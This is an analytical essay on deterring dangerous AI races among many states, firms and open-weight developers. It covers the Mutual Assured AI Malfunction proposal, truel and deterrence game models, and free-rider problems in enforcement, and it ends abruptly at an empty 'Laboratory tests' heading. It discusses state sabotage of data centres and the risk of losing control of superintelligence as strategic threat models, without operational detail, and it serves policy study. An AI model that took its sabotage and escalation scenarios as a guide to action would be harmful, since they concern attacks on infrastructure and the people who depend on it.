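# Multipolar deterrence among many AI powers, firms and open-weight developers

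## What deterrence over AI requires and who the parties are

Deterrence means persuading an actor not to do something by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Cold War theorists focused mainly on how the United States and the Soviet Union could deter each other from a nuclear attack. Since 2025, some strategists have proposed that rival states could deter one another from pursuing the most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. These strategists mainly fear a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

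Multipolar deterrence is deterrence among more than two parties, and AI already involves many more. Private firms build the leading systems and run some of them in data centres abroad. Middle powers want systems of their own. These are states with significant economic or technical strength that cannot match the United States or China in frontier AI. Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters online so that anyone with suitable hardware can copy, run and modify the models.

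### What a deterrent threat needs

In a simple example with two states, the defender wants to keep the present balance of power. The challenger runs a frontier project (an effort to build AI at or beyond the most capable level yet reached) and is considering letting AI systems take over the research, in the hope of pulling far ahead. The defender announces that it will disable the challenger's data centres if that happens. Using invented values, the outcome for the challenger is worth 100 if it races and nobody stops it, 40 if it holds back and keeps an ordinary AI industry, and 10 if it races and the defender strikes.

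A threat is capable if carrying it out would hurt the target enough to make restraint the better choice. This threat is capable because it would leave the challenger with 10, less than the 40 it gets from restraint. If the defender had threatened only to expel a few diplomats, the challenger would still have been left with 95, and no amount of resolve on the defender's part would have deterred it.

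A threat is credible if its maker would find it worthwhile to carry out and its target believes it. A defender that expects missiles in return for its sabotage may prefer to live with the challenger's lead, and a challenger that can work this out will ignore the warning. Let W be the value to the challenger of winning the race, R the value of restraint and S the value of the outcome after a strike. If the challenger puts the chance of a strike at p, racing is worth (1 − p)W + pS to it on average, so it holds back only when p > (W − R)/(W − S). With R at 40 and S at 10, that threshold is two-thirds when W is 100 and rises to about 97% when W is 1,000. This is a problem for deterrence over AI, because the case for making such threats rests on the prize being enormous.

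The target must also be able to recognise the line, and it needs some assurance that it will be better off holding back. Both conditions are easy to neglect because they concern a challenger that complies. Suppose the challenger sees a chance q that the defender will strike by mistake or in bad faith even if it holds back, and leave it with the same 10. Holding back is then worth 40 − 30q. An unclear line lowers p, since the defender may miss a real violation, and raises q, since the defender may mistake routine work for a violation. With p at 60% and q at 30%, racing is worth 46 and restraint 31, so the challenger races even though the defender is not bluffing.

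Assurance can also fail without a strike. If the defender demands restraint but keeps racing itself, the challenger can no longer count on its 40. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr puts this side of the problem first and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

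The best-known plan for deterrence over AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of Scale AI. The name comes from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would survive to retaliate.

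The argument starts from what a rival stands to lose. A state with sole access to superintelligence might develop new weapons so fast that it could overwhelm every other state, perhaps neutralising their nuclear forces. A state that lost control of such a system could bring disaster on everyone. Rivals can accept neither outcome, and no promise of peaceful intentions would reassure them. They also have the means to intervene, since frontier AI depends on huge data centres, fragile chip supply chains and companies with lax security. Their options escalate from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattack to missile strikes on data centres and power plants. Any state that makes an aggressive bid for unilateral dominance should therefore expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that expectation should deter it.

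MAIM resembles MAD only in part. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that MAD relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on pre-emption, with rivals disabling a project before it succeeds. They would draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", or fully autonomous AI research and development, which is what tempts the challenger in the example above. They also want states to discuss their red lines with each other, leave AI facilities open to sabotage rather than harden them, and build up verification until it can partly replace threats.

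MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation, and one can be right without the other. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the forecast into three steps for the case in which the United States leads. He puts the chance that China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone obtains superintelligence at about 70%. If China does expect that, he gives a 60% chance of sabotage that sets US development back by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three steps occur. These are one analyst's judgements, and he treats the steps as largely independent, but they are a useful baseline because they describe the easy case with only two parties.

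Sabotage threats are one of three parts of the strategy, and Hendrycks and colleagues reserve them for rival superpowers. For "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states, they prescribe nonproliferation, under which governments keep advanced chips and the weights of dangerous models out of these actors' hands. This split follows nuclear policy, in which the superpowers deterred each other and cooperated to keep fissile material away from everyone else. The third part, competitiveness, concerns a state's own economic and military strength.

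Dividing the parties into rival superpowers and rogues is sensible, but it leaves out many of them. France, Japan and an allied government that hosts a US company's data centre are neither. A private firm is not a state, but it may conduct the research that provokes the threat. Open releases fit the division worst. Nonproliferation can keep weights secret only until somebody publishes them, and after that there is no single building to sabotage.

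The definition is wider than this. It covers a bid for dominance by any state, and it lets any rival disable the project. Much of the narrowing came in later discussion. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney note that the original refers to rival countries in general, but they assume for simplicity that the United States leads and China threatens. Writing alone, Delaney says that the logic fits any pair of rivals, and that Russia may have more reason than China to resort to sabotage because it cannot otherwise compete. He also treats the United States as a single decision-maker, while granting that independent companies make many of the key choices there. He argues that Washington would take more control once sabotage began. That may be right, but the threat of sabotage has to deter these companies before any sabotage begins.

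### The critics and the reply

Analysts disagree about whether the proposal would work even between two states. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) and Wildeford and Delaney cast doubt on whether rivals could see enough of each other's projects, agree on a red line or be sure of disabling a project. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that data centres are hard to hide, that ambiguous lines can still deter and that recursive self-improvement would take months or longer.

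Credibility is a separate and serious worry. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might risk nuclear war even with the lower steps on its escalation ladder. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that leaders might still take the risk, as US leaders did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

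Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND question whether the threat can deter at all. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that halts its AI development loses its programme, which is roughly what a sabotaged state loses. In the example, restraint would then be worth 10 instead of 40, and holding back would not be the better choice even if a strike were certain. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM ties its threats to especially risky methods, so a state that avoids those methods keeps its programme. They add that even a state bent on racing would have to spend heavily on protecting its facilities, which would slow it down. Their first point restores the value of restraint to 40, provided that ordinary AI development stays clearly distinguishable from the forbidden kind.

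Another objection is that deterrence gets harder as the number of parties grows. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) applies this to negotiated restraint, which would itself require credible deterrence. It warns that as AI development spreads to more countries, there are more actors to satisfy, and that if fewer states align with Washington or Beijing, the two can no longer count on bringing their allies along. Other critics of MAIM argue more bluntly that many competing actors mean more flashpoints, more misreadings and more chances for a limited strike to grow into a war. This argument has some force because pairs of potential enemies multiply faster than states do. Two states form one pair, five form ten, and ten form forty-five.

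Counting does not settle the matter, though, because an extra enforcer (a state that carries out, or might carry out, a threat against a forbidden project) changes the value of both racing and restraint for the challenger. In the blurred-line example, the challenger faces a 60% chance of a strike if it races and 30% if it holds back. If a second defender has the same odds and decides independently, the chance that at least one of them strikes rises to 84% if the challenger races and 51% if it does not. Racing is now worth 24.4 and restraint 24.7, so the challenger slightly prefers to hold back. Deterrence has improved, but a strike is more likely whichever choice the challenger makes, and a state that complies is now attacked more often than not. Critics and defenders of MAIM can each find support in this result, depending on whether they take stability to mean that nobody races or that nobody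 strikes.

Hendrycks and Khoja's published reply does not directly address this problem. They argue that premature attacks and poor visibility are dangers of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that agreed escalation steps and verification would reduce them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) are less sure. In *Against racing to AGI*, they find that both a race and a deterrence regime raise the risk of nuclear escalation, and they decline to say which raises it more. Hendrycks and Khoja also hold that the prospect of sabotage deters whether or not anyone can trace it. That is plausible with two rivals, but with six, a victim that cannot tell who struck may retaliate against the wrong state.

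In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja cite third parties as further reasons for alarm. They write that even allies would have grounds to worry about a state that attempted a recursion, and that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. They do not work out how the threats of several such states would combine.

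In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND's Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose resilience as another way to deter AI-fuelled conflict. One advantage is that a state can invest in resilience without first working out which of many rivals to threaten.

### The parties at the end of 2026

US companies led AI development in November 2026, and the leader among them was changing within days. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking, with a score of 65, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and claimed a 5.5-point advantage over Fable 5.2 on a test of multi-step professional work, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a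 Japanese news roundup. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counted 44 models released during the year by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A rival that wanted to stop "the American project" would have to choose among several companies' projects, and crippling one might put another in the lead.

These firms have their own financial ties and technical capabilities. FORSMILE reports that when Anthropic listed its shares in November, it also sold about $26 billion of stock privately to seven companies, including Nvidia, Anthropic's competitor Google and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. OpenAI currently decides who may use its GPT-6 Cyber model, and restricts it to approved security customers. PYMNTS reports that in testing, the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. This ability could be used for sabotage as well as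 defence.

Chinese developers release both closed and open-weight models. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November as a closed model, available only through its own service, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Baidu published the weights of a lower-cost model the same month. El Badil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026), an Arabic-language news report, lists DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash as the open-weight entry in its comparison of leading models. Nvidia left sales of data-centre computing to China out of its revenue forecast for the next quarter.

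Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, but they spread to developers in other countries. The news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI reports in *Models & labs* that the US company Cognition trained its SWE-2.1 coding model on an open-weight base from Moonshot AI of Beijing. Because the base model's weights are already public, no threat against Moonshot's facilities could withdraw them.

Three French researchers founded Mistral, Europe's best-known AI developer, in Paris in 2023. The company has released many of its models as open weights. It gives France and the European Union a stake in frontier AI, though they remain behind the two leaders, and it raises the possibility that other middle powers will enter the race or help police it.

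Other states matter because they host AI data centers or produce chips. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, and OpenAI and its partners said they would build a one-gigawatt cluster there. An attack on that cluster would be an attack on the Emirates as well as on an American firm. Taiwan is also exposed because, as Rendall and colleagues note, it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already a possible cause of war between China and the United States.

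Most countries have neither a frontier developer nor a major foreign data centre, but they differ in their ability to deter others. Russia has little frontier AI but a large nuclear arsenal, so it could threaten a project it cannot match. A small state without such weapons would bear the consequences of a lost race or a runaway system and could do very little to deter either.

With this many parties, it is unclear whether a threat is aimed at the company that trains a model, the government that licenses it or the country that hosts the computers. It is also unclear who would carry out the threat when several states could act and each would rather leave the burden and the danger to another. A state that threatens its rivals must decide whom it is protecting, and whether its guarantee covers an ally's laboratory or a data centre on an ally's soil. All of this depends on knowing who trained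 a model, who released it or who attacked a data centre, because a state cannot direct a threat at a party it cannot identify.

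## Formal models with three players

In the example with a second defender, the extra state changed the challenger's odds but made no choices. A real third state can join a fight, stay out, or wait for the other two to weaken each other, and both know this when they decide what to do. Game theorists have studied this kind of problem for decades, nearly always without AI in mind.

### Three players who can shoot or pass

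A truel is a duel with three people. It began as a brain-teaser in puzzle books. In *The simultaneous truel* (1972), Kilgour analysed the version in which everyone fires at once. In 1975 he analysed the version in which players take turns.

Suppose A hits its target with probability 1/3, B with probability 2/3, and C every time. They fire in the order A, B, C, repeating until one is left. Each player wants only to be the last survivor, knows all three accuracies, and may miss on purpose.

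It helps to solve the duel between A and B first, with A to fire. A's first shot hits with probability 1/3. If A misses, B misses with probability 1/3, and if both miss, the duel starts over. So A's chance of winning, p, satisfies p = 1/3 + (2/3)(1/3)p, which gives p = 3/7. Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* gives the general formula: a player with accuracy x who fires first at a player with accuracy y wins with probability x/(x + y − xy).

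Now suppose all three are alive and A opens by firing into the air. B fires at C, because C would otherwise use its turn to shoot B, the more dangerous of its two opponents. Two things can happen:

- B hits, with probability 2/3. A then fires first in a duel with B and wins with probability 3/7.
- B misses, with probability 1/3. C shoots B, and A gets one shot at C before C kills it, so A wins with probability 1/3.

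A's overall chance of surviving is (2/3)(3/7) + (1/3)(1/3) = 25/63, or about 40%. B survives only by hitting C and then winning the duel, which has probability (2/3)(4/7) = 24/63. C survives only if B misses and then A misses, which has probability (1/3)(2/3) = 14/63. Futility Closet (2010), which takes the puzzle from David Silverman's book *Your Move*, gives the same three results.

A does worse by shooting to kill. If A fires at C and hits, B has the first shot in the duel that follows, and A wins it with probability only (1/3)(3/7) = 1/7. If A misses, the game continues as though A had fired into the air. A's chance of winning is therefore (1/3)(1/7) + (2/3)(25/63) = 59/189, or about 31%. Firing at B is even worse, at 50/189, because if A hits, C shoots next and never misses.

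C fares worst because its accuracy makes it B's target, and it gets a turn only if B misses. But the firing order matters as much as accuracy. The table shows results for the same three accuracies under different firing rules.

| Firing rule | A survives (accuracy 1/3) | B survives (accuracy 2/3) | C survives (accuracy 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In turn: A, B, C | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| In turn: A, C, B | 33% | 0% | 67% |
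| Next shooter drawn at random | 29% | 33% | 38% |
| Everyone fires at once | 78% | 0% | 15% |

In the two versions with fixed turns, A wastes its first shot. In the other two, each player fires at the stronger of its opponents. When everyone fires at once, there is a 7% chance that nobody survives. The row for simultaneous fire shows only one of several possible results, because C is certain to hit B in the first round and B therefore loses nothing by aiming elsewhere.

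Moving C ahead of B in the shooting order is enough to change C's chance of survival from the lowest to the highest. C also does best when the next shooter is drawn at random, though its chance is below the 50% it would have if everyone picked targets blindly. C loses that advantage too when the players are closer in skill. Amengual and Toral's *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* analyzes random turns with accuracies of 1, 0.8 and 0.5. The survival chances are 29%, 35% and 36% respectively, the reverse of the order of skill. In their simulations with more than three players, the best shot does worse as the number of players grows, because everyone else aims at it.

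The right to pass helps the weakest player only when turns are fixed and the middle player is likely enough to hit the strongest. Toral and Amengual give the exact condition in *Distribution of winners in truel games*. If A hit 10% of the time, B 20% and C always, A would have a slightly better chance of winning by firing at C (16%) than by passing (15%), because B would probably miss C.

The strongest player can also come out ahead by holding its fire. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* describes an equilibrium (a set of plans that no player can improve on by changing only its own) in which the two better shots go first and sometimes pass instead of shooting. If all three pass in a row, the game ends with no prize for anyone, so once the two stronger players have passed, the weakest has to shoot at somebody. The stronger players in effect collude without communicating. This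 result depends heavily on the rule that peace is worth nothing, so it is a poor guide to states that would be content with a stalemate.

### When nobody fires

In models of deterrence, each player would rather live alongside two rivals than die. Suppose all three are perfect shots, take turns and face no last round. A player that kills one rival gives the next shot to the other, who has a strong reason to shoot back. This threat of retaliation is both capable and credible, so nobody firing is an equilibrium. The same logic explains a finding from Kilgour and Brams's 1997 survey, reported in *Truel in the Sun* (2020), that more than one player can survive when ammunition is unlimited because no player wants to shoot first.

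A truce among three players breaks down when they know which round will be the last. Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000), in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, study players who never miss and who want above all to survive, and after that want as few rivals as possible to survive. The last player to fire will shoot because no one can retaliate, and the others foresee this and shoot sooner. No version of the game has an equilibrium in which all three survive. With several rounds, exactly one player survives if they take turns, and none if they fire simultaneously. With a single round, one or two survive if they take turns, and one or none if they fire simultaneously.

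The answer changes if the players can make an enforceable agreement. Bossert and colleagues show that with simultaneous fire, no player or pair could guarantee itself a better result by abandoning an agreement that all three hold their fire. Even without enforcement, players have some reason to keep the agreement, because a lone defector kills one rival and then faces the other in a duel that kills them both. Still, Kilgour and Brams list the fragility of pacts among their most robust findings.

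Adding a fourth player who never misses can break the truce. If one of the four kills another, the three survivors each have the reason just given to hold their fire, since anyone who punished the killer would end up in a duel with the other player firing first. The killer therefore goes unpunished, provided the remaining three do settle into a truce. Donald Knuth argued in 1973 that it is best for everyone to pass only when there are exactly three players, but Chow (1996), in *Archive discussion*, a post to an internet newsgroup, reports that Knuth agreed his paper was seriously flawed. The four-player argument at least shows that a truce among three need not extend to a larger group, which matters for any game with many possible enforcers.

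### The truel applied to AI sabotage

Suppose the players in a truel are two leading AI states and a third state with a weaker programme, and each shot is an act of sabotage. The leaders are the better shots, and the third state gains when they sabotage each other. By the truel's logic, the third state should stay out and each leader should target the other, however hostile the third state is. The truce gives the leaders a reason to hold back, because a leader that disables its main rival still has to face the third state.

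That reason is weaker if the race has a last round. A state that reached superintelligence first might be beyond punishment, so its rivals would see the weeks before that point as their last chance to strike. Each would want to strike before the others, so attacks could come earlier, as shooting does in the models with a fixed number of rounds. Slow progress with no clear finish line would be safer in this respect.

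The assumption that fits AI worst is that a player who is shot is out of the game. A sabotaged AI project loses time and equipment but can start again. This strengthens deterrence in one way, because a victim that recovers can retaliate alongside the third state, and the first attacker then faces two counterattacks instead of one. It also weakens deterrence, because each counterattack only delays the attacker, and a state that values winning highly enough may accept the delay.

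Accuracy isn't fixed either. A cyberattack may reveal the flaw it used, which the defender can then repair, so a state's second shot may be worse than its first. Better AI could also improve a state's ability to attack. Ferguson lets players choose their accuracies in sequence before a truel with random turns. The first player chooses 1/2, the second chooses perfect aim, and the third chooses just under 1/2. Their winning chances are about 1/4, 1/3 and 5/12 respectively, so the weakest player does best. A state might likewise keep its sabotage capability modest to avoid attention. But Ferguson's players can see each other's exact choices, whereas states keep their cyber capabilities secret and may attack a country that only looks dangerous.

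In the truel, a player who stays out is also unharmed by the fight between the other two, which might not be true in a conflict over AI. If the leaders' fight damaged chip factories or power equipment that the third state needed, its programme would suffer even if nobody had targeted it.

### Zagare's double deterrence game

All the players in a truel have the same basic aim, whereas a defender and a challenger want different things. *Double deterrence* (Zagare, 2023), a study for a US Strategic Command project, models one defender facing two challengers. Existing two-player theory can handle challengers that pursue unrelated disputes or act as a single bloc, so Zagare concentrates on the case where the second challenger gets a chance to act only if the first has upset the status quo.

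The game runs as follows:

1. The first challenger makes a demand or does nothing. If it does nothing, the game ends.
2. The defender complies with the demand or defies it.
3. If the defender complies, the second challenger may make a demand of its own, which the defender again accepts or defies.
4. If the defender defies the first challenger, that challenger backs down or presses on. If it presses on, the second challenger joins the conflict or stays out.

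In an AI version of this game, the defender is a leading state that opposes projects to fully automate AI research and threatens to sabotage them. The first challenger is the other leading state, which makes a demand by starting such a project. The second challenger is a third state, which could start its own project or exploit the leaders' fight. The game has seven outcomes.

| Outcome | How it comes about | AI version |
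|---|---|---|
| Status quo | The first challenger makes no demand | Nobody starts a forbidden project |
| First challenger wins | The defender complies and the second challenger makes no demand | The rival's project goes ahead |
| Both challengers win | The defender complies with both | Both projects go ahead |
| Defender wins | The defender defies and the first challenger backs down | The rival stops its project |
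| Conflict with the second challenger only | The defender complies with the first and defies the second | The rival's project goes ahead while the defender sabotages the third state's |
| Conflict with the first challenger only | The first presses on and the second stays out | The two leaders sabotage each other |
| Conflict with both | The first presses on and the second joins | The third state attacks the defender too |

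The outcome depends on the players' preferences, which Zagare sorts into types, including four for the defender. A staunch defender would fight both challengers at once rather than let the first one win, and would also fight the second one alone. A semi-staunch defender would fight over the first demand, but if it had complied with that one, it would comply with the second too. A submissive defender prefers compliance to any conflict. A semi-submissive defender complies with the first challenger and fights the second.

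A hesitant first challenger backs down when defied, a determined one presses on, and a cautious one presses on only if it expects the second challenger to join.

The second challenger varies in two ways. A persistent one will risk a conflict to make its own demand after the defender has complied with the first, while a restrained one will not. An opportunistic one joins a conflict that is already under way, while a reluctant one stays out. Zagare assumes that a persistent challenger is also opportunistic, so there are three types of second challenger. Combined with four types of defender and three of first challenger, they make 36 cases.

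Each case can be solved by working backwards from the last move. In one case, the defender is submissive, the first challenger is hesitant, and the second challenger is persistent and opportunistic. The second challenger would join any fight between the others. The first challenger would still rather back down than fight, so the defender can safely defy it, even though the defender would also rather give in than fight. The first challenger foresees this and makes no demand. Deterrence succeeds without a credible threat from the defender because the first challenger can't credibly threaten to press on.

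Applying Zagare's rules to all 36 cases, deterrence holds in 26 and fails in 10:

- It holds in all 12 cases with a hesitant first challenger.
- It holds in the 12 cases in which a staunch or semi-staunch defender faces a determined or cautious challenger.
- In the remaining 12 cases, a submissive or semi-submissive defender faces a determined or cautious challenger, and deterrence holds in only two. In both, the first challenger is cautious and the second is reluctant to join.

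Zagare finds that the second challenger's type makes a significant difference in only four of the 36 cases. He concludes that the defender should concentrate on the first challenger, because the second never gets a chance to act if the first is deterred.

The conclusion depends heavily on how he defines a staunch defender. He assumes that a defender willing to fight one challenger is also willing to fight two, and he says that the effect of weakening this assumption needs more work. One plausible alternative is a defender that would fight the first challenger alone but would comply rather than fight both. If the second challenger is reluctant, this defender will defy a determined first challenger, so that challenger makes no demand. If the second challenger is opportunistic, the defender will comply, so the first can safely make its demand. Whether deterrence works then depends on the second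 challenger's willingness to join. A leading AI state that could manage reprisals from one rival but not from two would be in this position.

### Uncertainty and the danger zone near parity

The 36 cases assume that every player knows the others' preferences. Zagare drops this assumption in a simpler version of the game that at first leaves out the second challenger. If the defender is very likely to be staunch, the challenger never makes a demand. If the defender is very likely to be submissive, the result depends on the challenger. One that is probably hesitant sometimes bluffs, but the status quo usually survives. One that is probably determined makes its demand and usually wins.

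Between these extremes, a determined challenger makes a demand, which leads to conflict if the defender is staunch, and a hesitant challenger does not. There can also be a more peaceful equilibrium, in which the challenger makes no demand because it believes that even a submissive defender would call its bluff. This equilibrium always exists alongside one of the less peaceful ones, so the players may not settle on it.

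The second challenger matters most in this middle range, because a cautious first challenger behaves like a determined one if it thinks the second will join, and like a hesitant one if not. Zagare calls this range the danger zone, and expects it when a rising challenger has almost caught up with a defender or has just overtaken it.

In AI, the danger zone could last longer or recur, because two states with similar programmes might trade the lead several times instead of passing each other once. But even if their models were equally good, their threats might not be equally credible. A state could trail in AI research and still have skilled hackers and a strong reason to use them. The danger depends on how the states compare in their willingness and ability to carry out threats, which is harder to measure than the quality of their models.

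A third state that gains from a fight between the leaders is naturally opportunistic, so the danger zone is where it could do most harm. It might promise to support the challenger, encouraging a demand that the challenger would not have made alone. It might also try to start the fight, perhaps by planting false evidence of a forbidden project. Zagare's game allows neither, because the second challenger cannot move until the first has made a demand. A defender that followed his advice and watched only its main rival could miss a third state that was provoking both of them.

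The assumption of stable preferences is also doubtful. Zagare keeps the defender's credibility constant, but a government might become much more willing to fight after seeing a rival's AI improve itself, or less willing after using up its best means of sabotage. The game is played only once, so a defender has no reason to fight one challenger to build a reputation with the next. It also leaves out any ally that the defender has promised to protect.

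### Why three states cannot all have parity

Parity between two states is at least possible. Suppose instead that three states have arsenals of size a, b and c, and that each wants to match the other two combined:

a ≥ b + c, b ≥ a + c and c ≥ a + b.

Adding these gives a + b + c ≥ 2(a + b + c), which is impossible if the arsenals are positive.

The problem appears even if only two of the states insist on the standard. Adding the first two conditions gives c ≤ 0, so at most one of three armed states can match the other two combined.

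Andrew Krepinevich, a US defence analyst, applied this argument to China's nuclear build-up in *The New Nuclear Age* (2022). The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. If China reached the same number, the United States would need 3,100 to match both rivals. Russia would then face a combined 4,650 and would have reason to build more. Robert Litwak of the Wilson Center argues in *Tripolar Instability* that steps one state takes against a second can also threaten the third. For example, a larger US arsenal meant for Russia would still worry China.

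One reply is that deterrence doesn't require parity. A state needs enough weapons that those surviving an attack could inflict unacceptable damage in return. If that takes 100 warheads for each rival, then 200 on submarines that nobody can find would deter both, however many warheads the rivals own. All three states could meet that standard at once. Charles Glaser, James Acton and Steve Fetter argue along these lines in *The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Can Deter Both China and Russia* (2023). Zagare reaches a compatible position from his own theory, favouring minimum deterrence and opposing arsenals far larger than retaliation requires. China also relied for decades on a much smaller arsenal than either superpower's.

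This reply is convincing if weapons can survive an attack. If a state keeps most of its warheads in vulnerable silos, two rivals attacking together can destroy more of them than either could alone, so warhead numbers matter again. A government that wants to destroy its rivals' weapons before launch also needs more warheads as the number of targets grows.

Sabotage threats against AI projects seem to depend on parity even less than nuclear threats do. A threat to disable a rival's data centres only has to be capable and credible, which doesn't require as many data centres or hackers as both rivals combined. Even a third state with a small AI programme might therefore deter both leaders.

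Parity is harder to dismiss when states compete over AI capability itself. Nuclear deterrence can rest on a fixed amount of damage that no government would accept, but states threaten sabotage because they fear that one state will get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. No fixed amount of computing power protects against that if a rival can always build more. Suppose three states hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the computing power used for frontier AI. The leader is ahead of either rival alone, but the two rivals would have 60% if they pooled their resources. The leader might try to keep them apart, or strike before they could combine.

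Relative size also limits what a third state can gain from the leaders' sabotage. Suppose the leaders have 45 units of computing power each and the third state has 10. If the leaders destroy half of each other's capacity, the third state's share rises from 10% to about 18%, but each leader still has more than twice its capacity. The leaders would have to destroy more than three-quarters of each other's capacity to fall to its level. In a truel, a single hit can put the weakest player into the final duel, but a weak AI state could still be in third place after its rivals had seriously damaged each other.

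## Enforcement when many states could act

In the truel and in Zagare's game, the third state can gain from a fight between the other two. But a forbidden AI project could threaten every other state at once. Each would then want the project stopped but would prefer that another state do it, because a state that disables the project's data centres makes the others safer too but faces the owner's retaliation alone.

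### Waiting for someone else to strike

Michael Taylor and Hugh Ward analysed this kind of problem in *Chickens, Whales and Lumpy Goods* (1982). In ordinary chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each hopes the other will swerve but would rather swerve than crash. In n-person chicken, a group loses something valuable unless enough members help protect it. Each member would help if its help would decide the outcome, but otherwise prefers to free-ride and leave the effort to others.

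In the simplest form, the volunteer's dilemma introduced by Diekmann (1985), one volunteer is enough to protect the whole group. Suppose N states could each stop the project alone, and all must decide at the same time. Stopping it is worth b to every state, but a state that acts loses c, which is less than b. A state that acts therefore gets b − c for certain, while one that abstains gets b if any other state acts and nothing otherwise.

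If every state abstains with the same probability q, the equilibrium is the point where acting and abstaining are equally attractive:

b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1)), so q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

Nobody acts with probability q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). The table shows the results when retaliation costs the enforcer half of what it gains.

| States able to act | Each abstains | Nobody strikes | At least one strikes |
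|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 71% | 35% | 65% |
| 5 | 84% | 42% | 58% |
| 10 | 93% | 46% | 54% |

The challenger in the original two-state example holds back if the chance of a strike exceeds two-thirds. One or two potential enforcers would therefore deter it, but three would not. Adding a defender strengthened deterrence earlier because each defender's chance of striking was fixed. Here, each state becomes less likely to strike when others could do so instead.

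As the number of states grows, the chance that nobody acts approaches c/b. Free-riding therefore matters less when states greatly fear the project and expect only mild retaliation. If c is a tenth of b, the chance that nobody acts never exceeds 10%. But a bigger prize also makes the challenger harder to deter. When winning was worth 1,000 to the challenger, deterring it took about a 97% chance of a strike. Two potential enforcers would exceed that threshold, with a 99% chance of a strike, but five would fall short, at 94%.

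The probabilities can represent a challenger's uncertainty about which states will act, even though governments don't decide on acts of war at random. The game has N other equilibria, one for each state, in which that state acts and the others rely on it. It is difficult to settle which state that will be.

A state can avoid enforcement by making itself unable to do it, for instance by passing a law against offensive cyber operations. With two players, one player's reputation for refusing to cooperate can push the other into doing the work. *The Risks of a Reputation for Toughness* (Ward, 1987) found that this strategy can be risky in larger groups. If many states rule themselves out, there may not be enough left to stop the project.

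The order in which states decide can also shift the burden of enforcement. If the order is known and each state sees the earlier choices, all of them pass until the last, which has to act because nobody else is left to do it. Konrad (2024), in *The collective security dilemma of preemptive strikes*, studied potential victims of raids who can strike the raiders first. The fewest raids occurred when the most attractive target decided last.

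### When one enforcer is not enough

Suppose stopping the project takes two states, and a lone attempt fails but still provokes retaliation. A state then gains by acting only if exactly one other state acts. If five states each act independently with the same probability, the chance that exactly one of the other four acts is at most 42%. If c is half of b, that chance is too low for any state to act. The only equilibrium in which all five behave alike is the one in which none acts.

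A lower c helps but doesn't remove this danger. If c is a fifth of b, there is an equilibrium in which each state acts 55% of the time and they stop the project 87% of the time, about as often as five states would if one enforcer were enough. But it is also still an equilibrium for every state to stand aside, so a coalition with strong reasons to act can fail because its members expect it to fail.

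If enforcement requires every state, no state can free-ride, because the attempt fails if any state stays out. Each state must instead trust the others to act. If c is half of b, a state should act only if it sees more than a 50% chance that all the others will. When each of the others is 90% likely to act, that chance is 66% in a group of five and 39% in a group of ten.

Recent models of AI competition offer little help in analyzing enforcement by many states. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interests if the state considers losing control harmful enough. They model only two states, on the grounds that few places have the necessary computing power and talent. That is a reasonable limit on who can build superintelligence, but many more states could sabotage a project. The states in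 the model also choose only between racing and pausing, so it doesn't cover enforcement.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an older model that allows more than two competitors. In that model, extra development teams can increase the danger of a disaster by encouraging everyone to neglect safety. The model has no enforcers either.

### Laboratory tests

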